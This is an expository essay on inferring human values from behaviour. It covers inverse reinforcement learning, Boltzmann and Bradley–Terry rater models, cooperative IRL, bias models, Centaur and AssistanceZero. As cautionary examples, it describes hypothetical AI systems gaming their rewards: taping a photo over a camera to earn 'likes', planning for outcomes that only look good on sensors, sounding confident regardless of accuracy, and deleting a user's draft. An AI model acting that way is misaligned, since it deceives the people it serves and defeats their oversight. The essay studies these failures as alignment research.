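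Armstrong suggests that the two purposes seem like one to us because people predict each other with an instinctive empathy that uses their own goals and their own sense of what is reasonable. An AI could predict us by other means. The commenter Veedrac objected that people really do prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that denying this would be a factual error. Veedrac compared a reward function to a temperature scale. We could number temperatures upwards or downwards, but some things would still be hotter than others.

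The comparison with temperature is good, but it helps only if the AI can tell which end of the scale is hot. We can tell by touch or by boiling some water. Veedrac thinks the felt difference between happiness and suffering distinguishes the two ends of the preference scale in the same way, and a record of behaviour leaves out this evidence. Armstrong replied that preferences needn't be objective so long as the AI separates people's preferences from their mistakes as we would. Both therefore think the AI needs something besides accurate predictions of behaviour, though Veedrac thinks it could find this by studying minds and Armstrong thinks we have to provide it.

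### Predicting a like button

Steiner illustrates the gap between prediction and values with a like button. People press the button when they judge an outcome to be good. An AI learns to predict when they will press it, and then takes the action with the highest predicted chance of a press. If the AI predicts perfectly, it has learned what makes people press the button. Good outcomes often make them press it, but a nice picture in front of the camera they are watching through does too.

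Suppose you ask an AI to have coffee ready when you get home. On the way, you look at the kitchen through a camera and decide whether to press "like". In this invented example, you press it 90% of the time when the camera shows real coffee, which sometimes looks weak on the screen, and 99% of the time when a photograph of perfect coffee is taped over the lens. The AI predicts both figures correctly and tapes up the photograph because that is more likely to get a "like", so there is no coffee when you get home. Better training wouldn't help, because the AI's predictions were already correct.

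An agent-shaped model explains the press by a desire and a belief. You want coffee, and you press the button because you see some on the screen and believe it is there. The photograph makes you believe there is coffee when there is none. If coffee is worth 1 to you and an empty cup 0, making coffee scores 1 and taping up the photograph scores 0, even though the model also predicts that the photograph would get more presses. Steiner accepts that such a model would not be the best at predicting button presses. Its advantage is that it can represent the difference between an outcome being good and people labelling it good.

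The agent-shaped model doesn't follow from the data, however. If nobody covered the camera during training, "wants coffee" and "wants the screen to show coffee" predict the same presses, and both are desires. Petersen discusses the same ambiguity in a machine that gets a reward for seeing piles of paperclips and could tape a picture in front of its camera. He proposes rewarding it through several senses, so that it also needs the feel of wire and the tinkling of clips. It then becomes more plausible that its goal is actual paperclips rather than pictures. With the coffee, the observer could notice that you go to the kitchen, drink from the cup and complain if it is empty. Someone could still insist that you only want that whole series of sensations, and we would need something like Lewis's principle of charity to reject this.

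A predictor may even contain the information we need. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those results would look good on camera but be catastrophic in reality. To predict the picture correctly, the AI may have to represent the fact that somebody has tampered with the camera. But that fact is unlabeled within the AI's internal calculations, and the planner evaluates actions only by the predicted picture.

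### Values and the level of description

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, Steiner claims that values appear only in a narrow zone of abstraction. This gives a more general reason why training an AI for prediction might produce a model that leaves values out. An AI with ample resources can predict more by describing people at a lower level. If it knows that someone prefers tea, it can predict which drink they will make. With a model of their nerves and muscles, it might also predict which hand they will use and when they will spill some. Dennett's Martians are the extreme case, since they predict human behavior from physics alone.

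Steiner uses this argument against relying on the words "what this person wants" to pick out the right concept in an AI trained on both text and sensory data to connect words with things. He expects this method to fail if the AI is powerful enough, because the AI will then divide up the world differently from us and extend our words to new cases in ways we wouldn't. He allows that there may still be some way to make the method work in practice.

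A commenter replied that this is the ordinary problem of generalisation, performing well on cases outside the training data. The commenter argued that nobody will build very capable AI without solving it, so we can expect good solutions by the time they matter. Generalisation also needn't be perfect, because the AI could look for cases where reasonable interpretations of its data conflict and ask people about them.

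Steiner agreed that generalisation matters, but said that data alone don't determine how to continue a pattern. The model and the training procedure have to determine the rest. For example, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a neural network during training, improves image recognition because its designers chose a method that suits the fairly smooth boundaries between kinds of image.

He also thinks that "generalisation" covers several different tasks. An AI with a large set of human answers to moral questions might have to predict answers to more questions of the same kind. It might have to predict answers about situations that nobody in the data considered, which is like learning to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then having to write 33. Or it might have to give better answers than the people who supplied the data. Progress on the first task needn't help with the other two.

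The commenter is probably right that capable AI will need to handle new situations well. But whether its answers are better than people's depends on what counts as better, which again raises Christiano's problem of identifying mistakes. Asking people more questions is of limited help. Steiner points out that people contradict themselves about remote situations, spend too little time on them, and sometimes answer to protect their self-image. So, later in the discussion, he says he wants the AI to model the person answering and treat their preferences as objects in that model.

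The other main objection is that Steiner's argument proves too much. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* notes that every brain develops its own way of representing ideas, but a traveller can still learn what people value in a foreign country. Steiner accepts that his argument applies to people too. People who agree about everyday life often disagree about imaginary dilemmas and utopias, as we would expect if their concepts differ. He thinks travellers succeed because they talk to people and learn the concepts those people use. A traveller who saw only a snippet of behaviour would do much worse, and many proposals for learning values put an AI in that position.

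This reply weakens the original claim somewhat. If travellers succeed by sharing concepts, two minds can encode the world differently at a low level without harm, as long as their concepts match where it matters. The concepts of an AI that learns mostly from human writing might match ours in this way. Writers say that someone is thirsty or wants to go home, and almost never describe what their neurons are doing, so modelling people at the level of biology would do little to help a system predict text. Some evidence about how far such systems capture human behaviour has appeared since Steiner wrote in 2019.

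### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur to predict what people do in any experiment that can be put into words. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict only the words that recorded human responses.

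They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gave a higher probability to what people did. Psychologists had designed each specialised model for a particular kind of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama alone | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
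| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

If these are natural logarithms, 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to a person's actual response, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur did better than them in all but one experiment. The logical-reasoning result is less impressive than it looks. The questions came from a law-school admission test with five answers per question, and if participants were choosing among all five, an even guess would score 1.61.

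Other tests suggest that Centaur captures something specifically human. Binz and colleagues had it predict moves in economic games, some made by people and some by an artificial agent with matching statistics. It predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's only 35% of the time. They also simulated whole experiments with it, including the two-step task, which distinguishes people who repeat whatever brought a reward from people who work out which choice leads where. Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of the two, as human runs do.

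The results for Llama alone are the most direct evidence on whether text preserves human concepts. Without any training on Psych-101, it predicted people almost as well on average as the specialised models did. Binz and colleagues also tried to predict brain scans of people doing the two-step task from the models' internal representations, and reported that Centaur's were closer to human brain activity than Llama's. But Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found high alignment with brain activity in models without Centaur's additional training. Ordinary training on text therefore seems to be enough for much of the alignment.

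This is encouraging but not decisive evidence for the shortcut that Steiner rejected. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that a model's internal states can correlate with a person's brain activity just because the model and the person are working on the same task. A correlation during a game about spaceships and treasure is also weak evidence that a model's concept of a good life matches ours, or would keep matching in a world that no writer has described.

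Da Pelo and colleagues also reject the claim that Centaur explains how people think. They call the inference from similar performance to similar mechanisms the ascription fallacy. Centaur was trained to match human responses, so a close match is unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce the same responses. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, without training them on it, and these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. This experiment covers a single task, so it doesn't show that the other models would match Centaur across all 160. But the general criticism that different mechanisms could produce the same responses doesn't depend on the experiment, and it resembles the no-free-lunch theorem.

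Centaur, the best predictor of people, has no part that anyone designed to represent preferences. Some of the specialised models do, such as prospect theory, which includes a rule for how much people value gains and losses. An algorithm that selected models by accuracy alone would nearly always choose Centaur over these. Steiner's worry about losing the preferences therefore came true, but not for the reason he gave, because Centaur's improvement didn't come from a lower level of description. It works with words throughout and contains almost no biology.

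With the amounts of data that psychologists have now, Steiner's score, which subtracts a model's complexity from its usefulness, could well favour the small models with explicit preferences instead. Centaur's average advantage over the specialised models was 0.13 nats, or about 0.19 bits, per choice. If that held for all 10.7 million choices, it would save about 2 million bits. Centaur's roughly 105 million additional parameters take up 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, even without counting Llama itself, so it would need about nine billion choices to save as many bits as they take up. The raw size of a network exaggerates its complexity, since there are usually much shorter ways to describe it, but here the parameters take up more than 800 times as many bits as they would save.

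### Whether Centaur reveals what people value

Binz and colleagues set out to predict behaviour and don't claim to have inferred anyone's values. Centaur gives an observer a rough version of Christiano's table of what people would do. The observer still needs a human model to get values from the table.

Suppose that 70% of people accept a medical treatment when the leaflet gives the chance of survival, that 30% accept it when the leaflet gives the equivalent chance of death, and that Centaur predicts both percentages exactly. (The figures are invented, but this kind of effect is well known.) Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the first figure implies that people prefer treatment by 0.85, and the second that they prefer to go without it by 0.85. Either leaflet, or both, may be misleading people. We couldn't learn which from perfect predictions about further leaflets, because a predictor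 has to reproduce the effect of the wording whether or not that effect is a mistake.

Researchers can fit a small agent-shaped model to Centaur's simulated choices. Binz and colleagues did this for a task of choosing between two sources of reward. They estimated how much weight Centaur gave to reward and how much to gaining information, then compared these estimates with those for people. Such estimates could be useful because simulated choices are easy to collect. But the division into reward and information came from the psychologists who designed the small model, and using Centaur in place of real participants adds data without testing that division.

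One could also describe a person to Centaur and have it predict their answer to "What do you want?" This looks more promising because people talk about their values directly, but Centaur would be predicting what the person would say, including any boasting or self-deception. The observer would therefore still need something like Lewis's principle of truthfulness.

The experiments are a further limitation, because in many of them the researchers told people to collect points or treasure, so the choices mostly show how people pursue a goal somebody else set. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a wider version of this difficulty, which he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their actions can ever show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that this is possible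 because values have a rational structure, in which some values generate others. Someone who wants to do well in an exam tomorrow probably also wants a quiet street tonight, even if they have never done anything about the noise. He recommends making such inferences with Bayesian theory-of-mind models, which explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. An AI could use Centaur's predictions as evidence for such a model, but the beliefs and desires would be part of the model from the start.

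## The main candidate models of human choice and what each gives up

If preferences have to be part of a human model from the start, the model also needs an assumption about how they lead to behaviour. Researchers have tried assuming that people choose perfectly, make random mistakes, are trying to teach, or have particular weaknesses, and have also tried learning the connection from data. A strict assumption lets an observer infer a lot from a few actions, but the inferences go wrong for anyone who doesn't fit it. Loosening the assumption makes it fit more people but leaves the observer with more to infer, and if it is loose enough, the observer can't distinguish a person's values from the rest of the model.

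### Perfect optimisers and people who slip

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed that people always take the best action available:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "demonstration by expert" for the assumption that the person acts optimally. Under this assumption, if someone makes tea even once, the observer can rule out every reward function that makes coffee the better choice. But a single mistake can also rule out the true reward function. If a coffee lover once picks up the wrong tin, the observer has to conclude that tea was at least as good. And if someone makes tea on some evenings and coffee on others, in what the observer takes to be the same state, the observer has to conclude that the two drinks are worth exactly the same to them.

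The model also takes a lot of computation to use, because the observer has to work out the best policy for each candidate reward function it tests. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is intractable outside the simplest problems.

The Boltzmann rule takes about as much computation, since it needs the same Q-values, but it can account for occasional mistakes because it gives every action some probability. In an interview with Filan, Rohin Shah argued that a human model should give all actions a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann rule does this without assuming much else. But he accepted that a learner using the rule interprets repeated mistakes as preferences, as with the coffee lover who picks up the front tin every morning.

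### The people who rate chatbot answers

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually rely on a Boltzmann model of the rater. The rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices, the developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). They assume that the rater picks the first answer with probability

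$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect those probabilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a score as an absolute utility.

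The rule is still the usual choice in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the most common way of training reward models uses it, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise data. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes the rule and its extension to longer rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, as pervasive in the later stages of training language models. None of these works counts how many developers use the rule, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents a commercial system that uses it in reward models built from Llama 3.1 70B.

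The rule is a crude model of people because it assumes that a rater has one hidden reward function and departs from it only at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways this fails. Raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. Their judgement of an answer may depend on what they are comparing it with, and a single score has to cover qualities as different as safety and helpfulness. The rule can represent two equally good answers by giving each an even chance of being picked, but a rater who must choose one cannot report a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes training on graded judgements instead of binary choices.

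Repeated mistakes are the more serious problem here too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. If they pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, its fitted score will be higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The reward model then treats confidence as something raters want, and a chatbot that maximises the score will sound confident whether or not it is right.

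### A person who is trying to teach

The models so far treat people as if nobody were watching them. But someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may act differently, as when a cook slows down and holds up each ingredient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this situation as a game between a person and a machine on the same side. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the machine's, and θ stands for what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The pair try to maximise

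$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Nothing in this formula mentions teaching, but the person benefits if the machine learns θ, so teaching can be worth some immediate loss.

In the paper's example, a person wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A perfect optimiser makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the machine assumes the person is a perfect optimiser and starts with all values of θ equally likely, it infers from the two staples only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person had made one of each, the machine would have inferred that they value the two equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have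 lost 0.02 at the start and gained 4.1 later.

Once the person and the machine both expect this, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, making 92 staples and nothing else is worth the same as making 51 of each, so 92(1 − θ) = 51. The machine now learns more from the person's first two items than it would from an expert's.

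Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a map to show it which areas are valuable. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teacher visited the other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot learned better from the teacher on every measure they used.

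The pedagogic model misreads people who aren't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A teacher who thinks the grass is fine will always walk on it to show this, while an ordinary walker who thinks so is equally likely to use either. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If it expects an ordinary walker, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it expects a teacher, the probability rises to 1, even though the person may have taken the pavement by chance. Milli and Dragan prove that, under fairly general conditions, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake.

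Computation is the other difficulty. In the most direct method, a planner chooses at each step an action for the machine and a rule giving the person's action for every possible θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two cooks who can each add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the planner has 4² × 4 = 64 combinations to consider. With 20 recipes, it would have about 4.4 trillion. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by working out the person's response from the machine's intended plan, which leaves only the machine's four actions to compare. Their method also works for a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so the person needn't choose perfectly. But they still have to know their own θ, and many people would struggle to say what they value,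 even to themselves.

### The café and the doughnut shop

A person sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a scene like this to show how the preferences we infer depend on our model of the person.

If the person is a perfect optimiser who knows that both places are open, they must value the doughnut at least as much as the café. The shop is on the way to the café, so the walk up to the door doesn't support any other conclusion.

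The temptation model assumes that people overvalue whatever is close at hand. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of an action as

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1 + kd} + E\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

where U is the utility of the outcome, d is how far off it is, and k sets how steeply its appeal falls with delay. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with these expected utilities in place of the Q-values. Let k be 1, and suppose the café is worth 10 and a doughnut 6. At the start the café is five minutes away and the shop three, so the café's appeal is 10/6 = 1.67 and the doughnut's is 6/4 = 1.5. The person sets off for the café. At the shop door the doughnut's appeal is 6, while the café is still two minutes away and has an appeal of 10/3 = 3.3, so the person goes in.

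An observer who knows k can run this calculation backwards. If the person set out for the café and then gave in, the café must be worth more than 1.5 times the doughnut, or they wouldn't have chosen it at the start, and less than 3 times, or they would have walked past the shop. The observer attributes to the person the preference without the discount, which favours the café.

The false-belief model can explain the choice without temptation. Perhaps the person remembered on the way that the café often closes on Mondays. If they think it is open with probability q, going there has an expected value of 10q, so they will choose the doughnut if q is below 0.6. If they are certain that the café is shut, their choice gives no information about how much they like the café.

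| Human model | What the observer infers | How a machine could help |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | The doughnut is worth at least as much as the café | Order doughnuts |
| Temptation | The café is worth 1.5 to 3 times as much | Suggest a route that avoids the shop |
| False belief | The person thought the café was probably shut | Tell them that it is open |

More evidence could separate these explanations. If the person goes to the café after hearing that it is open, they probably had a false belief. If they still go into the shop but later start taking a longer route around it, temptation is more likely. Evans and colleagues distinguish "naive" people, who don't foresee that they will give in, from "sophisticated" people, who foresee it and plan around it. In the formula, a naive person predicts their next action, a', using today's delays, while a sophisticated person uses the delays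 they will face when they get there.

Their version of the story also includes an identical doughnut shop closer to the starting point. A perfect optimiser who wanted a doughnut would have gone there, so the perfect-optimiser model can't explain the walk, and the Boltzmann rule can explain it only as the result of a lot of noise. When 31 people wrote their own explanations of the walk, they mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs (such as not knowing about the nearer shop) or a preference for the second shop's doughnuts. The algorithm ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, which makes it less likely at the outset. But another group of participants, who knew that the walker was well informed and had seen two earlier trips to the café, rated temptation highest.

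In a further test, the walker chose doughnuts on two trips and on a third took the long way round to the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts, because the walker chose them more often. The full model put the probability of a preference for the café at 0.59, and 54% of 50 participants also thought the walker preferred the café. This supports the model only weakly, because the 7-point margin of error includes an even split. The comparison also tests only whether the algorithm judges people as other people do, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard.

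Modelling a bias correctly can even make a biased person's preferences easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer their preference.

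The obvious weakness is that somebody has to choose which biases to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student was too optimistic about the time, but an observer whose model of the student includes only temptation as a bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

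Adding more biases to the model makes the computation longer. Evans and colleagues try every combination on a grid of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner. With ten values for each of these five unknowns, the observer would have to simulate 100,000 people. It would also need to see the real person in varied situations, because a single walk past a doughnut shop fits many of the simulated people about equally well.

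### Planners who search only so far

People also fail because they can't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model this limit directly. Their simulated person has a goal g, such as reaching a blue gem in a maze, and looks for a plan by exploring possible future states one at a time. The number of states they explore before they stop, η, varies at random:

$$\eta \sim \text{NegativeBinomial}(r, q)$$

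Here q is the chance of carrying on after each state and r is the number of times the person has to feel like giving up before they do. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, as in most of the experiments, they explore 38 states on average. They tend to explore the promising ones first:

$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto \exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$$

In this formula, f is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is (it isn't the discount factor here). When the search ends, the person follows the partial plan they have found and plans again only if it runs out or something unexpected happens.

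Because the randomness is in the planning, a mistake can still show an observer what the person wants. In one maze, the simulated person uses their only key on a door that brings them closer to the blue gem, without realising that they needed two other keys first. They can no longer reach the gem, but using the key there is good evidence that they wanted it. In another maze, the person turns back to fetch a key they had missed. The Boltzmann rule treats turning back as a few random steps, so an observer using it continued to believe that the person wanted a different gem.

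To make such inferences, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and drops any that the person's next move contradicts. It extends a plan only when the person reaches its end, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal. In the maze with keys, this method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for Bayesian IRL with the Boltzmann rule. Halfway through the person's path, it ranked the right goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 33% for Bayesian IRL.

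The second figure is what guessing among three gems would give. Bayesian IRL had explored 250,000 states and still not found usable policies, so the result mainly reflects how much computation it needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that saw the person's whole path in advance and could focus on the relevant states. Three quarters of the way along the path, this version was slightly ahead of the limited-search model, at 80% against 74%. Better evidence for the human model itself comes from eight people who watched ten of these paths and judged what the person in the maze wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search model's and at 0.51 with those of this version of Bayesian IRL, though eight people is a very small sample.

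The model needs a description of the environment in a formal planning language and a list of possible goals (3 to 20 in these experiments). It also cannot represent temptation. If the person in the maze had stopped to pick up a red gem because it was shiny, the observer would probably have concluded that the red gem was the goal.

### Planners learned from data

Since nobody can list all the ways people go wrong, Shah and colleagues tried to learn them. Their planner is a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training adjusts the planner and the reward functions until the network's policies match the person's. The network imitates the steps of value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy.

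Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that an observer can't infer both a person's planner and their rewards from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two other assumptions. In the first version, the observer knows the person's reward function in some environments, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains a neural network to copy a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

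The "people" in the experiment were also simulations, of twelve kinds. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Six kinds chose without noise: one was optimal, two overvalued nearby rewards (one naively, one in a sophisticated way), one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy counterparts that chose by the Boltzmann rule. The observer was given 8,000 policies from each kind and, in the first version, the rewards behind 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how often each method predicted the person's next action after the walls had moved. Accuracy is rarely high on this test because several actions are often equally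 good.

| Method | Reward, average of all twelve (%) | Reward, optimal person (%) | Actions predicted, optimal person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal, then fixed | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational, then fixed | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
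| Learned planner, no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm, not learned | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

The learned planner with no starting point predicted actions best but recovered almost none of the reward. Its network had a place for the reward function, but nothing in the training made that place represent what the person wanted. As Shah explained to Filan, the planner and the reward together produced the right behaviour, but the reward alone was close to arbitrary. For the optimal person, the exact algorithm made the worst predictions and recovered the reward best. An observer who chose the human model that predicted best would have picked the worst one for inferring values.

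With either of the two extra assumptions, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming that everyone is optimal or that everyone is Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from planning with a network, which is only approximate, dwarfs this benefit. That is too pessimistic a summary of their results. The exact algorithm beat the planner learned from known rewards for all six noise-free people, including the biased ones, but the learned planner did better for five of the six noisy people, often by a wide margin. With the plain Boltzmann chooser, it recovered 91.4% of the reward, against 8.7% for the exact algorithm.

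The method's need for data is a bigger obstacle to using it on real people. Nobody will demonstrate 8,000 complete policies, and we rarely know exactly what someone wants even in a few situations. Filan suggested that experimenters could pay participants in lottery tickets. By the usual theory of choice under risk, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, so the experimenter would know the reward function. This would work for laboratory tasks, but people may make different mistakes outside the laboratory.

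### Eight human models for a Minecraft assistant

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared human models on real behaviour in a much larger task. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that hasn't seen the plan has to work out what the person is building and help. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Like cooperative IRL, this is a game in which both players share a reward that only the person knows. The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with.

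They built eight models of people. Two assumed that people pursue the goal as well as they can. One of these came from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a setting that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other from AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching ahead. Three more were trained to imitate five people, each using recordings of a different set of sessions. The people built houses alone in half of the 18 sessions and with an expert's help in the rest. The last three models used piKL, which searches for actions that achieve the goal but favours those that the imitation model rates as likely for a person. The table gives the versions that learned from all 18 sessions. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

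| Human model | Cross-entropy, person building alone | House completed after 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41 |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75 |
| Real people | – | 80 |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicted people worst. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, and if the figures use natural logarithms, giving them all equal probability would score about 9.9, better than the model's 12.23. Real people build more slowly than PPO and spend time on actions that PPO almost never takes. Imitation predicted actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real builders. The model with search was slightly less accurate than imitation but built at a realistic speed.

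Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with the others. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, and the researchers chose the one that had learned from all the sessions. In simulation, the assistant trained with that model reduced the building actions the person needed from about 245 to 179. Real participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

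This is the best evidence so far that a human model can be realistic and still have a fixed place for what the person wants. It helped that the researchers knew the goal in every session, because they had given each participant a blueprint. Shah and colleagues' first version also relied on knowing the goal. A few hours of building from a blueprint can show how people pursue a known goal. Most of what people care about comes without a blueprint, so the observer would have to infer the goal and the habits together.

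### Values that explain other values

All these models describe in detail how people choose but leave the reward function as a plain list of numbers. De Font-Reaulx argues that this loses information, because people value many things for the sake of other things. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can represent that she prefers being vaccinated and that she prefers being well, but not that the first preference depends on the second.

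He proposes to split the value of an outcome o into its value for its own sake, r(o), and the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of o on x is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't, using the person's own beliefs about the probabilities. Suppose Miriam counts the flu as −100 and staying well as 0, and thinks vaccination reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she counts the unpleasantness of the injection as −2, being vaccinated is worth 13 to her.

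An ordinary IRL program might record only that vaccination is worth 13. It would then predict that Miriam would want the injection even after learning she was already immune. In the structured model, the impact falls to zero and the injection is worth −2. The observer can also infer from Miriam's vaccination that she dislikes the flu, and then predict what she would think of other ways of avoiding it. De Font-Reaulx observes that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without having seen them react to one, because we know they value their health.

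The criticism doesn't apply to all of IRL. The Q-values in ordinary reinforcement learning already separate an immediate reward from its consequences, so they can represent why a person who likes coffee could sensibly choose tea at ten at night. De Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning has the basic tools to represent such relations, but says that IRL researchers often treat the total value of an outcome as if it were the reward. His proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. It also requires the observer to infer more, since Miriam's visit to the clinic would be equally consistent with her valuing injections at 13 and being indifferent to the flu. To tell which explanation is right, the observer needs to know what she believes or see what she does when her beliefs change.

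Even then, it may be unclear what to do with the answer. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless. The false-belief model of the doughnut buyer raises the same question, though that buyer would probably be glad to hear that the café was open.

The table compares the models. It includes Centaur, a language model trained to predict choices in psychology experiments, as an example of a model with no component designed to represent values. The realism entries are rough judgements.

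| Human model | Realism | Computing cost | Data needed | Place for values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | Low, since one slip can rule out the truth | High: a best policy for every candidate reward | A few choices | Fixed |
| Boltzmann chooser, including Bradley–Terry | Fair for random slips, poor for repeated mistakes | As above for long tasks, low for single comparisons | More choices, to average out slips | Fixed |
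| Cooperative teacher | Good only for people who are teaching | Very high without shortcuts | A few informative actions | Fixed |
| Named biases and false beliefs | Good if the list includes the right ones | Multiplies with each addition | Choices in varied situations | Fixed, but beliefs or biases may explain the same choice |
| Limited search | Good for failures of planning | Low per step, given a formal description of the task | Part of one attempt, and a list of goals | Fixed, as a goal |
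| Learned planner | Unknown for real people | High: trains a planner and rewards | Thousands of policies, plus known rewards or near-optimal behaviour | Present, but arbitrary without the extra assumptions |
| Imitation with search | Good in one building game | High: searches before each action | 18 sessions with known goals | Fixed, as a goal |
| Values that explain other values | Plausible but untested | Not yet measured | Evidence about beliefs as well as choices | Fixed, with structure inside it |
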